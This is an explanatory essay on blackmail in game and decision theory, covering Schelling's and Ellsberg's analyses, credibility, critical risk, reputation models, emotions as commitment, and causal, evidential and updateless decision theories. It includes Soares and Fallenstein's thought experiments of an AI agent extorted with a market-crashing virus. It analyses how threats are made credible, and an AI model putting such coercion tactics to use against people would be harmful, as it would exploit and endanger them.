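# Blackmailability: why some agents are worth threatening, and what commitment and decision theory say about it

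## How a threat works and what makes an agent open to blackmail

In everyday speech, blackmail is a demand for money backed by a threat to reveal a secret. Game theorists and decision theorists use the word more widely, for any demand backed by a threat that the threatener would have no reason to carry out if it could not influence the target. A kidnapper's ransom note and a bank robber's note to a teller both count, though theorists disagree about exactly which threats qualify.

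Targets do believe such threats, and often pay, even though carrying one out after a refusal usually leaves the threatener worse off. A reputation for paying then attracts more threats. An agent is *blackmailable* when others can predict that it will pay, or will pay often enough to make threatening it worthwhile. It is hard to say what such an agent should do, because paying can be the sensible response to each threat and also the reason the threats are made.

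Thomas Schelling was one of two American economists who worked out the basic analysis in the 1950s. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose, provided the other side can see that it has done so. Schelling's essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats blackmail alongside strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence. In a 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of the founding text of game theory, not from the text itself. The economist Roger Myerson (2009) wrote that Schelling approached game theory more as an outsider or critic, but credited him with a great influence on its methods.

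The other economist was Daniel Ellsberg, now far better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers. He gave his lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* in Boston on March 10, 1959, as the first of six public lectures on coercion. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with Air Force funding, reprinted it in 1968. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, judges Ellsberg's work largely independent of Schelling's, although the two men overlapped at RAND and must have talked.

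### A game with one threat in it

Suppose a threatener can either demand something from a target under threat or leave the target alone, in which case both end up with 0. If the target gives in to the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener gains 20. If the target refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat, in which case the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 1, or drop the matter, which leaves both at 0. The numbers measure how much each side cares about an outcome, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

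| What happens | Target | Threatener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −10 | +20 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener punishes | −100 | −1 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |

The standard way to solve a game like this is backward induction, which means working out what the last player to move would do, then what the player before it would do knowing that, and so on back to the start. Here the threatener moves last, after a refusal. It gets −1 if it punishes and 0 if it drops the matter, so it drops the matter. The target can predict this, so it knows it will lose nothing by refusing and 10 by paying, and it refuses. The threatener can predict the refusal, so it has nothing to gain from making the threat, and it won't make one if writing the note takes any effort.

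Another pair of strategies looks stable at first. The threatener makes the threat and plans to punish any refusal, and the target pays. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, since the threatener already gets 20 and the target would get −100 instead of −10. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. This one is stable only because the target never refuses, so the threatener never has to carry out a punishment it would abandon if the target did refuse. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, now called subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every player to act in its own interest at every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches. This equilibrium fails that standard. A threat is *credible* when the target has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out, so the threat in this game, as it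 stands, is not credible.

Many threats don't have this problem. Schelling observes that when a firm warns that it will cut its price if a competitor does, it is only telling the competitor about its own incentives. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) give a similar example in a stylised version of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States blockades the island and would rather fight than be seen to do nothing if Soviet ships run the blockade. The Soviet Union anticipates this and prefers to keep its ships away. Backward induction makes this threat credible and the blackmailer's threat empty, solely because the United States would prefer to carry out its threat at the last move and the blackmailer would not.

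A blackmailer therefore has to change its last move, which it can do by making a visible commitment, meaning anything that fixes its later action in advance. For example, it might hand the matter over to an agent who earns a salary only by punishing refusals. Nobody can then drop the matter, so the target has to choose between −10 and −100, and it pays. By giving up the option not to punish, the threatener raises its takings from 0 to 20. It also never loses the 1 that punishing would take, because the target doesn't refuse. Slantchev contrasts this with a promise, which its maker has to carry out when it works, whereas a threat is a burden to its maker only when it fails. Schelling noticed the counterintuitive consequence that the more certain punishment is to follow a refusal, the less likely anyone is to suffer it.

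The target can use the same trick if it moves early enough. Say it commits itself to refusing, in full view, before the threatener has committed to anything. The threatener can now leave the target alone for 0, or bluff and back down for 0, or bind itself to punish and end up at −1. It makes no committed threat, and the target keeps its 10. Timing is everything here, as Schelling stressed. A target that turns obstinate after the threatener has bound itself does not prevent the threat. It merely collects the −100. (What happens when both sides race to commit is a problem of its own.)

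### How sure the target has to be

Real targets seldom know whether a threatener has bound itself. They have to guess. Let *q* be the chance that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses. Refusing then costs the target 100 × *q* on average, and paying costs it 10 for certain. Paying is the cheaper course when 100 × *q* is more than 10, which is to say when *q* is above 10%. In general the dividing line is

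payment ÷ harm.

Ellsberg called this figure the *critical risk*. In Casselman's example, a victim would lose 20 by complying and 100 by being punished, so the critical risk is one in five.

The formula explains why fairly weak threats succeed. A target in the game above could be 85% sure that the threatener is bluffing and still do better, on average, by paying. A larger harm makes the threat work at even lower odds. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, a 1% chance of it would be enough. Schelling made the same observation about deterrence, but added that a threat can be too large if its size makes it hard to believe. The formula also doesn't compare the harm to the target with the harm to the threatener. In Schelling's example, a driver can get their way by threatening to smash someone's old car with their own new one.

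This assumes that paying ends the matter. If the threatener might punish the target anyway, paying is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. A blackmailer who seems likely to publish the photographs regardless therefore has little leverage. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling makes the same point about military threats, which work only if they carry an implied promise of restraint towards an enemy that complies.

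Ellsberg's own illustration was a robbery in New York in December 1958. An elderly woman placed a glass of colourless liquid on a teller's ledge, with a note saying that the glass held acid, that she had two men in the bank, and that the teller should fill a bag with banknotes. He gave her $3,420. Tim Harford's column, reprinted by InvestSMART as *The art of blackmail* (2013), points out that a quick-thinking teller might have felt safe refusing. The woman's best move would then have been to take her glass to another bank, since throwing the acid would only have earned her a longer sentence. This backward induction is sound, but it leaves out how little the teller had to lose by complying. The money belonged to the bank, so his critical risk was close to zero, and almost any chance of acid in the face was reason enough to hand it over. The glass turned out to contain tap water when police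 arrested the woman at a second hold-up.

Harford adds that a grandmother who robs banks has given people some reason to doubt that she will act sensibly. Ellsberg included apparent irrationality among four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something that it will forfeit by backing down, or leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. It can also appear irrational, or actually be so, for which his example was Hitler. All four are ways to raise *q*, as the victim sees it, above the critical risk. Ellsberg cautioned that the payoffs and risks are estimates in people's heads, which neither side can know precisely, and he concluded that successful blackmail is in the end an art.

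### When a threat is worth making

The threatener faces a gamble of its own. Suppose that it has to commit itself to punishing a refusal, because nobody would pay otherwise, and let *p* be the chance that the target pays. Write *g* for what the threatener gains if the target pays and *c* for what it loses if the target refuses. On average the threat brings in *p* × *g* and costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. It is worth making when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

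*p* > *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*).

With a gain of 20 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A target that pays one time in twenty is just worth threatening, since the threatener gains an average of 0.05 per attempt. If the target pays one time in twenty-five, the threatener loses an average of 0.16 per attempt. The threshold rises with the cost of carrying out the threat. If that cost were 5, the target would have to be at least 20% likely to pay, and if it were 20, at least 50%.

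An agent is blackmailable, by a given threatener and for a given demand, when the threatener's estimate of *p* is above *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*). The same agent may be blackmailable by someone who would lose little by punishing it and safe from someone who would lose more. The size of the harm isn't in the formula, but it affects *p*, because a target that fears a larger harm is more likely to give in.

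A bluffer does not intend to punish anyone, so its *c* is whatever it loses when a target calls the bluff, such as its reputation, or its liberty if the target goes to the police. If it would lose nothing, any chance of payment makes the attempt worthwhile. The woman with the tap water tried this kind of bluff, but she had more to lose than she had hoped.

The definition depends on what the threatener expects the agent to do, so what the agent would actually do matters only as far as the threatener can foresee it. An agent that others expect to pay receives a threat, and ends up at −10 if it pays or −100 if it refuses. An agent that others expect to refuse receives no threat and stays at 0, even if it would have paid. Once a committed threat has arrived, paying is better than refusing by 90, but nothing the agent does at that stage can return it to 0. An agent that received ten such threats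 and made the better choice each time would lose 100 points, while an agent that everyone knew would refuse would receive no threats and lose nothing.

One reply is that the paying agent did choose badly because it ignored its reputation, but this only applies if word gets out or the same threatener may come back. In those cases, paying can cost more than the sum demanded, since giving in encourages others to try, as the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes. If paying 10 today will bring two more demands of 10 that the agent will also meet, today's payment really costs 30, and the critical risk rises from 10% to 30%. An agent that counts these costs will sometimes refuse. If the payment is secret and the threatener will never return, paying costs only 10, and the agent still receives the threat if the threatener could work out in advance that it would reason this way. The main views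 on blackmail disagree about whether that shows a fault in the agent's reasoning or just bad luck in meeting someone who could predict it.

### Predictors and two theories of choice

Decision theorists call a party that forecasts an agent's choice, and acts on the forecast, a *predictor*. Thought experiments often feature one that is almost never wrong, but a blackmailer sizing up a victim is also a predictor, with only the victim's record and manner to go on. The accuracy of the forecast matters a great deal. Suppose half of all targets would pay and half would refuse, and a threatener can tell them apart 90% of the time. Of the targets it expects to refuse, one in ten will pay. That is above the 4.8% threshold, so the threatener goes after them as well, and the real refusers suffer along with the rest. They escape only if its forecasts are right more than 20 times in 21, or about 95% of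 the time. If the threatener lost 20 instead of 1 by punishing a refusal, any forecast better than a coin toss would be enough to spare them. When the threatener loses little by punishing, being resolute is poor protection unless others can recognise it with very little error.

According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, and works out what each act would cause in each of them. Anything the act cannot affect, including a forecast somebody has already made, stays fixed in the calculation. A causal decision theorist who has received a committed threat therefore pays, because they expect paying to cause a loss of 10 and refusing to cause a loss of 100. But if the agent can bind itself to refuse before the threatener decides whether to make the threat,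 and can let the threatener see this, CDT recommends doing so, because the binding causes the threatener to stay away.

According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. The agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. Ignoring causation usually makes no difference to the choice, because an act is mainly evidence of its own effects. But when a predictor is involved, the act can also be evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

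Suppose an unopened letter lies on the target's desk. If a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the target to pay, the letter contains a committed threat to make the target lose 100 unless it pays 10. Otherwise the letter contains nothing of interest. The target has to decide before opening it whether to meet any demand inside. Under CDT, the target takes the contents as fixed. Paying saves 90 if there is a demand, and the decision makes no difference if there isn't, so the target should decide to pay. Under EDT, the target treats its decision as evidence about the contents. Deciding to pay makes it 99% likely that the letter holds a demand, for an expected loss of 9.9. Deciding to refuse makes a demand only 1% likely, for an expected loss of 1, so the target should decide to refuse. Once the target has read the demand, however, refusing is no longer evidence that the letter is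 harmless. The choice is then between losing 10 and losing 100, so EDT also recommends paying.

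## The view that a rational victim pays unless bound in advance

Once a committed threat has arrived, the target can no longer change the forecast behind it. Its choice affects only the payment and the harm. In the previous section's game (the standard game from here on), a target that refused would be 90 worse off than if it paid, and would get nothing in return.

The target may well regret being the kind of agent that people threaten. A causal decision theorist can agree that this is unfortunate and still deny that it bears on whether to pay. Suppose burglars pick out houses with red doors. A homeowner who has been robbed may wish the door had been green, but painting it now won't bring back what was stolen. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends paying on similar grounds. Critics answer that a disposition to pay differs from the color of a door because the target exercises that disposition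 when it chooses.

On this view, a rational victim pays a blackmailer whenever paying leaves it better off, all effects considered. Refusing may be better if the threat is probably a bluff or if refusing would deter later threats. An agent that wants to be safe from threats therefore has to arrange beforehand that, when a demand comes, it will either prefer to refuse or be unable to pay.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

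Soares and Fallenstein (2014) challenge this view in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty gets hold of the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

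Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory and learns that the virus is in place. It can lose $100 million by paying or at least $150 million by refusing, so it pays. Even a risk-neutral researcher, with $100 million to gain and $150 million to lose, would deploy the virus only if they were more than 60% confident that the agent would pay. The researcher has that confidence because they can predict the agent's decision from the code, so they deploy the virus. If they predicted that the agent would refuse, they would leave it alone.

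CDT gives different advice if the choice comes earlier. If the agent's designers apply it while they are still writing the code, they should build an agent that refuses to pay. Their code will affect what the researcher later reads, and so whether the researcher deploys the virus. An agent that pays will lose $100 million, and one that refuses will lose nothing. An agent that can rewrite itself before the theft should likewise make itself refuse. If it is sure that it would otherwise become a victim, it should be willing to spend up to $100 million on the rewrite.

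Soares and Fallenstein consider this a defect. They observe that a causal agent will stop using CDT, if it can, whenever CDT is about to do badly against a predictor, which makes CDT an odd candidate for the ideal way to decide. A defender can reply that CDT gives different advice about writing the code and wiring the money because it judges acts by their effects, and only writing the code influences the forecast. Functional decision theorists go further than critics of CDT need to, and hold that an ideal agent would refuse without any rewriting. On the causal view the rewriting is essential, and the practical problem is how to do it when one's mind isn't made of editable code.

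### Ways for a target to tie its hands

Schelling collected devices for binding oneself in advance. He wrote mainly about bargainers who bind themselves in order to extract more, but he noticed that most of the devices also work for the person under threat. For each device, it matters how the threatener learns of it and how the target could get out of it.

The simplest way for a target to bind itself is to be out of reach. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom without someone to send the note to. Schelling suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, requiring the immediate confinement of all a kidnap victim's friends and relatives. Kidnappers would know about the law before choosing a victim, and the relatives couldn't undo it because the police would be holding them. Openly cutting the telephone line to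 avoid a threat works as well as losing the line in a storm, provided the threatener finds out in time.

Delegation puts the decision in the hands of someone who cannot give way. Some trucks in the 1950s carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. A time lock on a bank vault takes control away from the staff in the same way. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a course grade once it was on record, so a furious student had little reason to threaten them. In trade talks, a government can give its delegation authority to discuss only cheese and cars, so that its counterparts gain nothing by threatening a punitive tariff on something else. In all these cases a sign or a published rule makes the arrangement visible, and it is hard to undo because the person facing the threat lacks the authority. Delegation fails if the threatener can reach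 someone who has that authority, as when a robber knows where the bank manager lives.

A contract can attach a penalty to paying. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000. The seller sees the certified bet and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In the standard game, the penalty would have to be more than 90 to protect a target against a committed threat, because paying would then cost more than the 100 that refusing costs.

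This contract can fail because the third party who holds it receives nothing if the target refuses to pay the threatener. The threatener can therefore propose that the holder tear it up for a small fee. If the holder accepts 1, the target can pay 10 to the threatener and 1 to the holder, and everyone prefers that to the punishment. Schelling suggests making the bet with too many people to buy off, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A law against paying ransoms imposes the same kind of penalty, and no private party can waive it.

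A target can also stake its reputation by announcing that it will never pay. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States' public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. Paying would break that promise and damage the government's credibility, which gives it a further reason to refuse. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a formal model on the same principle, in which bargainers can commit themselves only because conceding carries a penalty.

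This device needs an audience that hears both the announcement and the outcome. A blackmailer can weaken it considerably by offering to keep the payment secret or by helping the target find an excuse. Schelling noted that a bargainer who wants to retreat must reinterpret the original pledge so that the retreat doesn't break it, and that the other side has good reason to supply such a reinterpretation. For example, if the target has sworn never to pay a ransom, the blackmailer can bill the payment as a consulting fee.

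### When a reputation pays for itself

Some targets have no contract or time lock and can rely only on their record. For them, each refusal is an investment. In the standard game, refusing a committed threat costs 90 more than paying it today. Each later demand that the refusal deters saves 10. Nine deterred demands exactly cover the cost, so refusing is worthwhile only if it deters more than nine. In general the number to beat is

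(harm − payment) ÷ payment.

If the harm were 30 instead of 100, a target would gain overall by refusing if that deterred three later demands. If later threateners had only an even chance of noticing each refusal, the target in the standard game would need to expect more than eighteen later demands for refusing to be worthwhile.

Impatience makes refusal harder to justify. Say the target expects one demand a year and weights each year's losses at 90% of the previous year's. Deterring every future demand is then worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90. If the target were any more impatient, it would lose more by refusing than it saved, even if the refusal deterred every future blackmailer. A target that may soon retire, die or go out of business also has less to gain from deterrence.

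The idea that refusing deters anyone also faces a problem, which Selten (1974) illustrated in *The Chain Store Paradox* with a fictitious chain that has branches in 20 towns. In each town, a competitor decides in turn whether to open. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it opens, both get 2 if the chain shares the market and 0 if the chain starts a price war. Opening corresponds to making a threat, sharing to paying, and the price war to refusing.

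The common-sense strategy is to start a price war early on to deter the remaining competitors. If this deters the first 17 competitors and the chain shares the last three towns, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2, or 91, compared with 40 if it shared every town. The chain would still earn more than 40, with a total of 41, if ten of the first 17 competitors opened anyway and met a price war.

In the last town, though, the chain has no competitors left to frighten, so it shares the market, and the twentieth competitor opens. A price war in town 19 can't change that outcome, so the chain will share there too, and the nineteenth competitor, foreseeing this, opens as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor opens, and the chain never fights and earns 40. By the same argument, a target that will face a known number of blackmailers pays all of them. In *Predation,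 Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out the strange implication that a competitor who has watched the chain fight in every town so far must still be certain that it will give way in the next one.

Selten expected even well-informed people to depart from this clear game-theoretic result, and he thought explaining their behavior would take a theory of limited rationality. If the supply of competitors were endless, there would be no last town for the argument to start from, but the game would then have many equilibria, and in some of them the chain never fights.

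### A small doubt about the target

In 1982, two pairs of economists found another way out that still assumes a last town and rational players. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, let the competitors suspect that the chain might enjoy price wars. In blackmail, this means threateners see a small chance that the target is a *diehard* who would never pay. An ordinary target then has a reputation to protect, because a single payment would prove that it isn't a diehard, and every later threatener would target it. It would therefore refuse any demand while many are still to come. Threateners can predict this, so they don't threaten it early in the series, and it benefits from its reputation without having to refuse anyone. Threats begin only near the end, when the reputation has few threats left to deter, and the ordinary target sometimes pays.

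In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, a doubt of only one in a thousand keeps competitors away as long as more than ten towns remain. But a competitor there needs at least an even chance of a peaceful response before it will open. The blackmailer in the standard game needs only a 4.8% chance of payment, and so is much harder to deter.

Their method shows how much harder this is. A threatener goes ahead only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below 20/21. Each refusal then multiplies the estimated chance that the target is a diehard by at least 21/20, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If that estimate starts at one in a thousand, up to 141 threats could go ahead and be refused before it is high enough to stop the next one. In the Kreps and Wilson example, each refusal at least doubles the estimate, so the limit is nine.

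Refusing is also worse for the victim in the standard game, where a refusal loses nine times what deterring one demand saves. In the main version of the model, deterring one competitor saves more than a price war costs. Kreps and Wilson show that the same pattern still appears when refusal is this harmful, if the series is long enough. A small doubt can therefore make refusal rational for a government or a large insurer that expects demands for decades, but it gives much less reason to refuse to a family that may face two kidnappers in a lifetime.

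Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a different kind of uncertainty. Their chain always loses by starting a price war, but competitors suspect that it may be following some simple rule, such as always fighting. As that suspicion shrinks towards nothing, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the chance that fear of one keeps a competitor out need not shrink too. The paradox may not return even if every threatener knows that the target would rather pay. If each is unsure whether the others know it, the target still has a reason to refuse, to deter any who might not know.

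But when the same threatener keeps returning and has a reputation of its own, Kreps and Wilson find that the two sides play a drawn-out game of chicken. Each hopes the other will give in first, and both can take losses for a long time, even though neither would fight over a single round.

### Pride and anger

A target may also prefer to refuse. Suppose that giving in to a bully would humiliate someone so badly that the shame is equivalent to a loss of 95. Paying then means a total loss of 105 and refusing a loss of 100, so they refuse, as CDT recommends, without having bound themselves or built a reputation. If threateners can see this preference, they never threaten the person, who therefore never feels the humiliation. Vengefulness can also make someone prefer to refuse, by making defiance satisfying enough to offset part of the harm.

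The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* that emotions such as rage, jealousy and love evolved by natural selection as internal commitment devices. Jack Hirshleifer, also an economist, developed the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Collins explains in *Emotions* that anger and guilt change a game's payoffs and therefore its equilibrium, so a reaction that looks irrational in the short term can benefit the person who has it. Schelling had already noticed that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

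An emotion protects its owner only if others can recognise it. Reed and DeScioli (2017) tested this in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole dollar. Before the proposal, the second player, who was in fact an actress, sent a written demand for either 50% or 70% and a short video of her face, looking either angry or neutral. Proposers offered more on average if she looked angry when demanding 70%. Her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%, presumably because people already believed that she would turn down less than half.

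The result supports the view that anger makes an implausible refusal more believable. But the stakes were a dollar, and the anger came from an actress following instructions. If trained people can show anger at will, a blackmailer with a lot of money at stake has reason to discount it. Anger is also at least as useful to threateners, who need their victims to believe they would carry out a punishment even if it hurt them too.

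### Making oneself irrational

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case, which he named "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into Parfit's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The man orders him to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the children one by one. Handing over the gold would be a mistake, because the man would probably then kill the whole family to stop them describing his car to the police. Ignoring the threat would also be a mistake, because he might shoot one child to show that he means it.

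Parfit has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the man can stop him. He reels about the room, declares that he loves his children and asks the man to kill them. When the man tortures him, Parfit says that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats no longer have any effect on him. The man can't open the safe, so he does best to run, and he has less reason to kill a witness who seems unable to note down his car's number. Parfit may do some harm while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and that risk is small compared with the one he has escaped.

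Taking the drug was clearly rational, but Parfit insists that the actions it led to were still irrational. He called such cases *rational irrationality* and used them against the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (Parfit 2001) applies the point to people who have made themselves disposed to ignore threats. It may be rational to acquire that disposition but irrational to act on it once doing so is plainly self-destructive.

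This gives the causal theorist an answer to Counterfactual Blackmail. The designers are right to build an agent that refuses, even though refusing would be a mistake if a threat somehow reached that agent. Some readers will find it sensible to judge the design and the refusal separately, while others will think that a theory of rational choice should not leave its followers wishing they were less rational.

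In the robbery, the drug works even though the threat has already been made, because the robber has only announced what he will do and is still free to leave. No drug would help against the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail, who has deployed a virus that will activate by itself. A target has to act before the threatener commits, and that commitment may come some time after the first threatening words.

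### What binding costs

Committing early enough can be harder than it sounds, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a variant they call Retro Blackmail. The researcher first steals the agent's original source code. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows this and will use the stolen code to predict whether the agent rewrites itself.

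An agent is safe if its original code would lead it to take the chance to rewrite itself, but a causal agent declines. It reasons that nothing it does now can change code that somebody copied earlier, so it can't affect the forecast. If the forecast is that it will pay, a rewrite would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this reasoning and deploys the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even spend $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the rewrite. Offering the agent the same chance before the theft would not have helped, because the thief was always going to work from the original code, so only the designers could have bound the agent in time.

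A commitment never to pay also deters a threatener only if the threatener knows about it and believes it. Schelling thought real obstinacy or disbelief might protect a target best, since it is more convincing than a performance. But if it fails to convince and the threatener commits itself anyway, both sides lose. Both would then like to back out, but may find no way to do so without breaking their commitments.

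Even a visible commitment won't deter everyone, because some threateners will not have heard of it and some will want to do the harm for its own sake. Suppose an unbound target would receive 100 committed threats over the years and pay 10 each time, losing 1,000 in total. If it binds itself to refuse and only five threats still arrive, each doing 100 in harm, it loses 500. If 20 still arrive, it loses 2,000 and would have been better off paying. Binding therefore leaves it better off only if it deters more than 90 of the 100 threats. In general, the share of threats that still arrive must be smaller than payment ÷ harm, which is again Ellsberg's critical risk.

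The ability to bind oneself can even invite a new kind of demand. Schelling describes a game in which one player threatens to harm the other unless the other immediately commits to a concession in a later round. A player known to be unable to make commitments would have been safe from this threat. A binding that works by removing a choice also cannot make exceptions for cases in which paying would have been wise. Schelling's kidnapping law would confine the relatives even if the kidnapper had never heard of the law and would have released the hostage for a small sum.

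## The view that a rational agent refuses without being bound

Binding oneself can be expensive, has to happen early, and may rule out payments that would have been sensible. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a rational agent does not need to do it. If an agent sees that refusing is the best policy, it can refuse when the demand comes, and a threatener who can predict the refusal will leave the agent alone.

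The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle that brings out the disagreement. A wealthy scholar who is very good at reading intentions offers to pay you $1 million at midnight if he believes then that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and then you would recover completely. By morning, he has either paid you or not. Kavka thought it irrational to drink, because by then drinking would only make you ill. But if you know that you will think this way in the morning, you can't sincerely intend to drink, so you don't get the money.

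Suppose, though, that you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that this would be rational if there were no easier way to convince the scholar, since $1 million is worth a bad night. He concludes that it must also be rational simply to decide to drink and then do so, which earns the same money without the couch. Kavka's supporters can answer that the couch leaves you nothing to decide in the morning, whereas without it you still have to choose to swallow the toxin for no benefit. Gauthier objects that this would leave rational people having to outwit their own rationality.

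### Gauthier's two views of threats

David Gauthier first applied this reasoning to people who make threats. Kavka had described a nuclear power that wants only to minimize harm. It can probably prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but its enemy would see through a bluff. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will only kill more people. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs Gauthier's answer in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). Forming the intention is rational because it has the best expected results. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too, even though it does no good.

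On this early view, an agent whose threat has failed reviews the reasoning that led it to make the threat. It carries the threat out if the threat was a good bet given what the agent knew then and the agent is now in the situation it foresaw.

David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Parfit judges the drug in the armed robbery in the same way. Mark Vorobej, whose argument MacIntosh reports, objected that even someone who judges dispositions instead of acts should not retaliate. The disposition to retaliate is useful only until an attack happens, so an agent that always wants the most useful disposition will drop it as soon as deterrence fails.

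By 1994 Gauthier had largely given up his defense of deterrence. He now held that an agent should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves it at least as well off as if it had never made one. In one of his examples, a farmer needs a neighbor's help with the harvest next week and promises to help with the neighbor's harvest the week after. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and returning the favor will take work and bring him no benefit. Even after helping, he is better off than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone, so he should keep his word.

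A failed threat doesn't pass this test. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops contributing. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves both without a usable lane. The farmer who made the threat would have done better to say nothing and repair the lane alone. Unlike a promise, which an agent keeps after it has worked, a threat is carried out after it has failed, and the failure shows that making it was a mistake. Gauthier admitted that this undercut his earlier papers, which he found somewhat embarrassing.

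The new test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and is otherwise worth nothing. It is then worth 6.4 on average, more than the 5 he gets by harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping a promise to help will leave him with 0 instead of 5, so he won't keep it. The only promise he can sincerely make is to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 on average to the neighbor, who can get 9 by turning him down, so they never make the deal.

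Gauthier's remedy was to apply the test to whole policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may cost more than it brings in, but the firm should go through with it if the policy has left the firm better off than it would have been without one. This makes some threats rational again, but not what Gauthier called apocalyptic threats, which would harm the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could ever benefit it.

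He said little about the target, beyond suggesting that "threat resistance" may be the rational policy towards people who make threats. The test is easy to apply to this policy, though. Suppose that, in the standard game, a target's policy of refusing has deterred some threats but one arrives anyway. Refusing it costs 100. Without the policy, the target would have paid 10 for this threat and 10 for each of the deterred ones, so refusing passes the test if the policy has deterred at least nine.

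A causal decision theorist also needs nine deterred threats to justify refusing, but counts only future ones. Gauthier counts past ones as well, which Parfit thought was a mistake. Parfit imagined that he had made himself disposed to ignore threats, and then faced someone who would blow him to pieces unless he handed over a coconut. If the disposition has only done harm, Gauthier's revised view allows him to drop it. But if it once saved his life, the revised view implies that he should keep the coconut and die. It seems odd that his choice should depend on a benefit he has already received and can't lose by giving way.

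The test also doesn't help someone who will meet only one blackmailer. If the blackmailer might threaten them by mistake, they know that refusing in that case would leave them worse off than if they had never resolved to refuse. They would then have good reason to give up the resolution, so on Gauthier's account they can't sincerely make it.

### Choosing a policy before looking

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defended a related idea, *resolute choice*. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently if it had come to the decision fresh. McClennen contrasted this with *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent works out which plans it would later abandon and picks the best of the others. A sophisticated victim foresees that they would pay and so looks for a time lock, which a resolute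 victim doesn't need to buy because they will refuse without it.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) turns this kind of resolve into a procedure. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One of its two main ideas is policy selection, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. The agent lists the possible policies, works out the expected result of each using the probabilities it had before observing anything, and picks the best. It then looks at what has happened and does what the chosen policy prescribes.

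In the sealed letter example from the first section, the writer predicts the target's response with 99% accuracy. The target has a decision to make only if it sees a threat, so it has two policies to compare.

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay if threatened | 99% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Refuse if threatened | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The target picks refusal, and it still refuses if it then opens the letter and finds a demand. An agent that follows EDT would switch to paying once it had read the demand, so it has a reason to leave the letter unopened. An updateless agent can read the letter safely because the contents won't change its policy.

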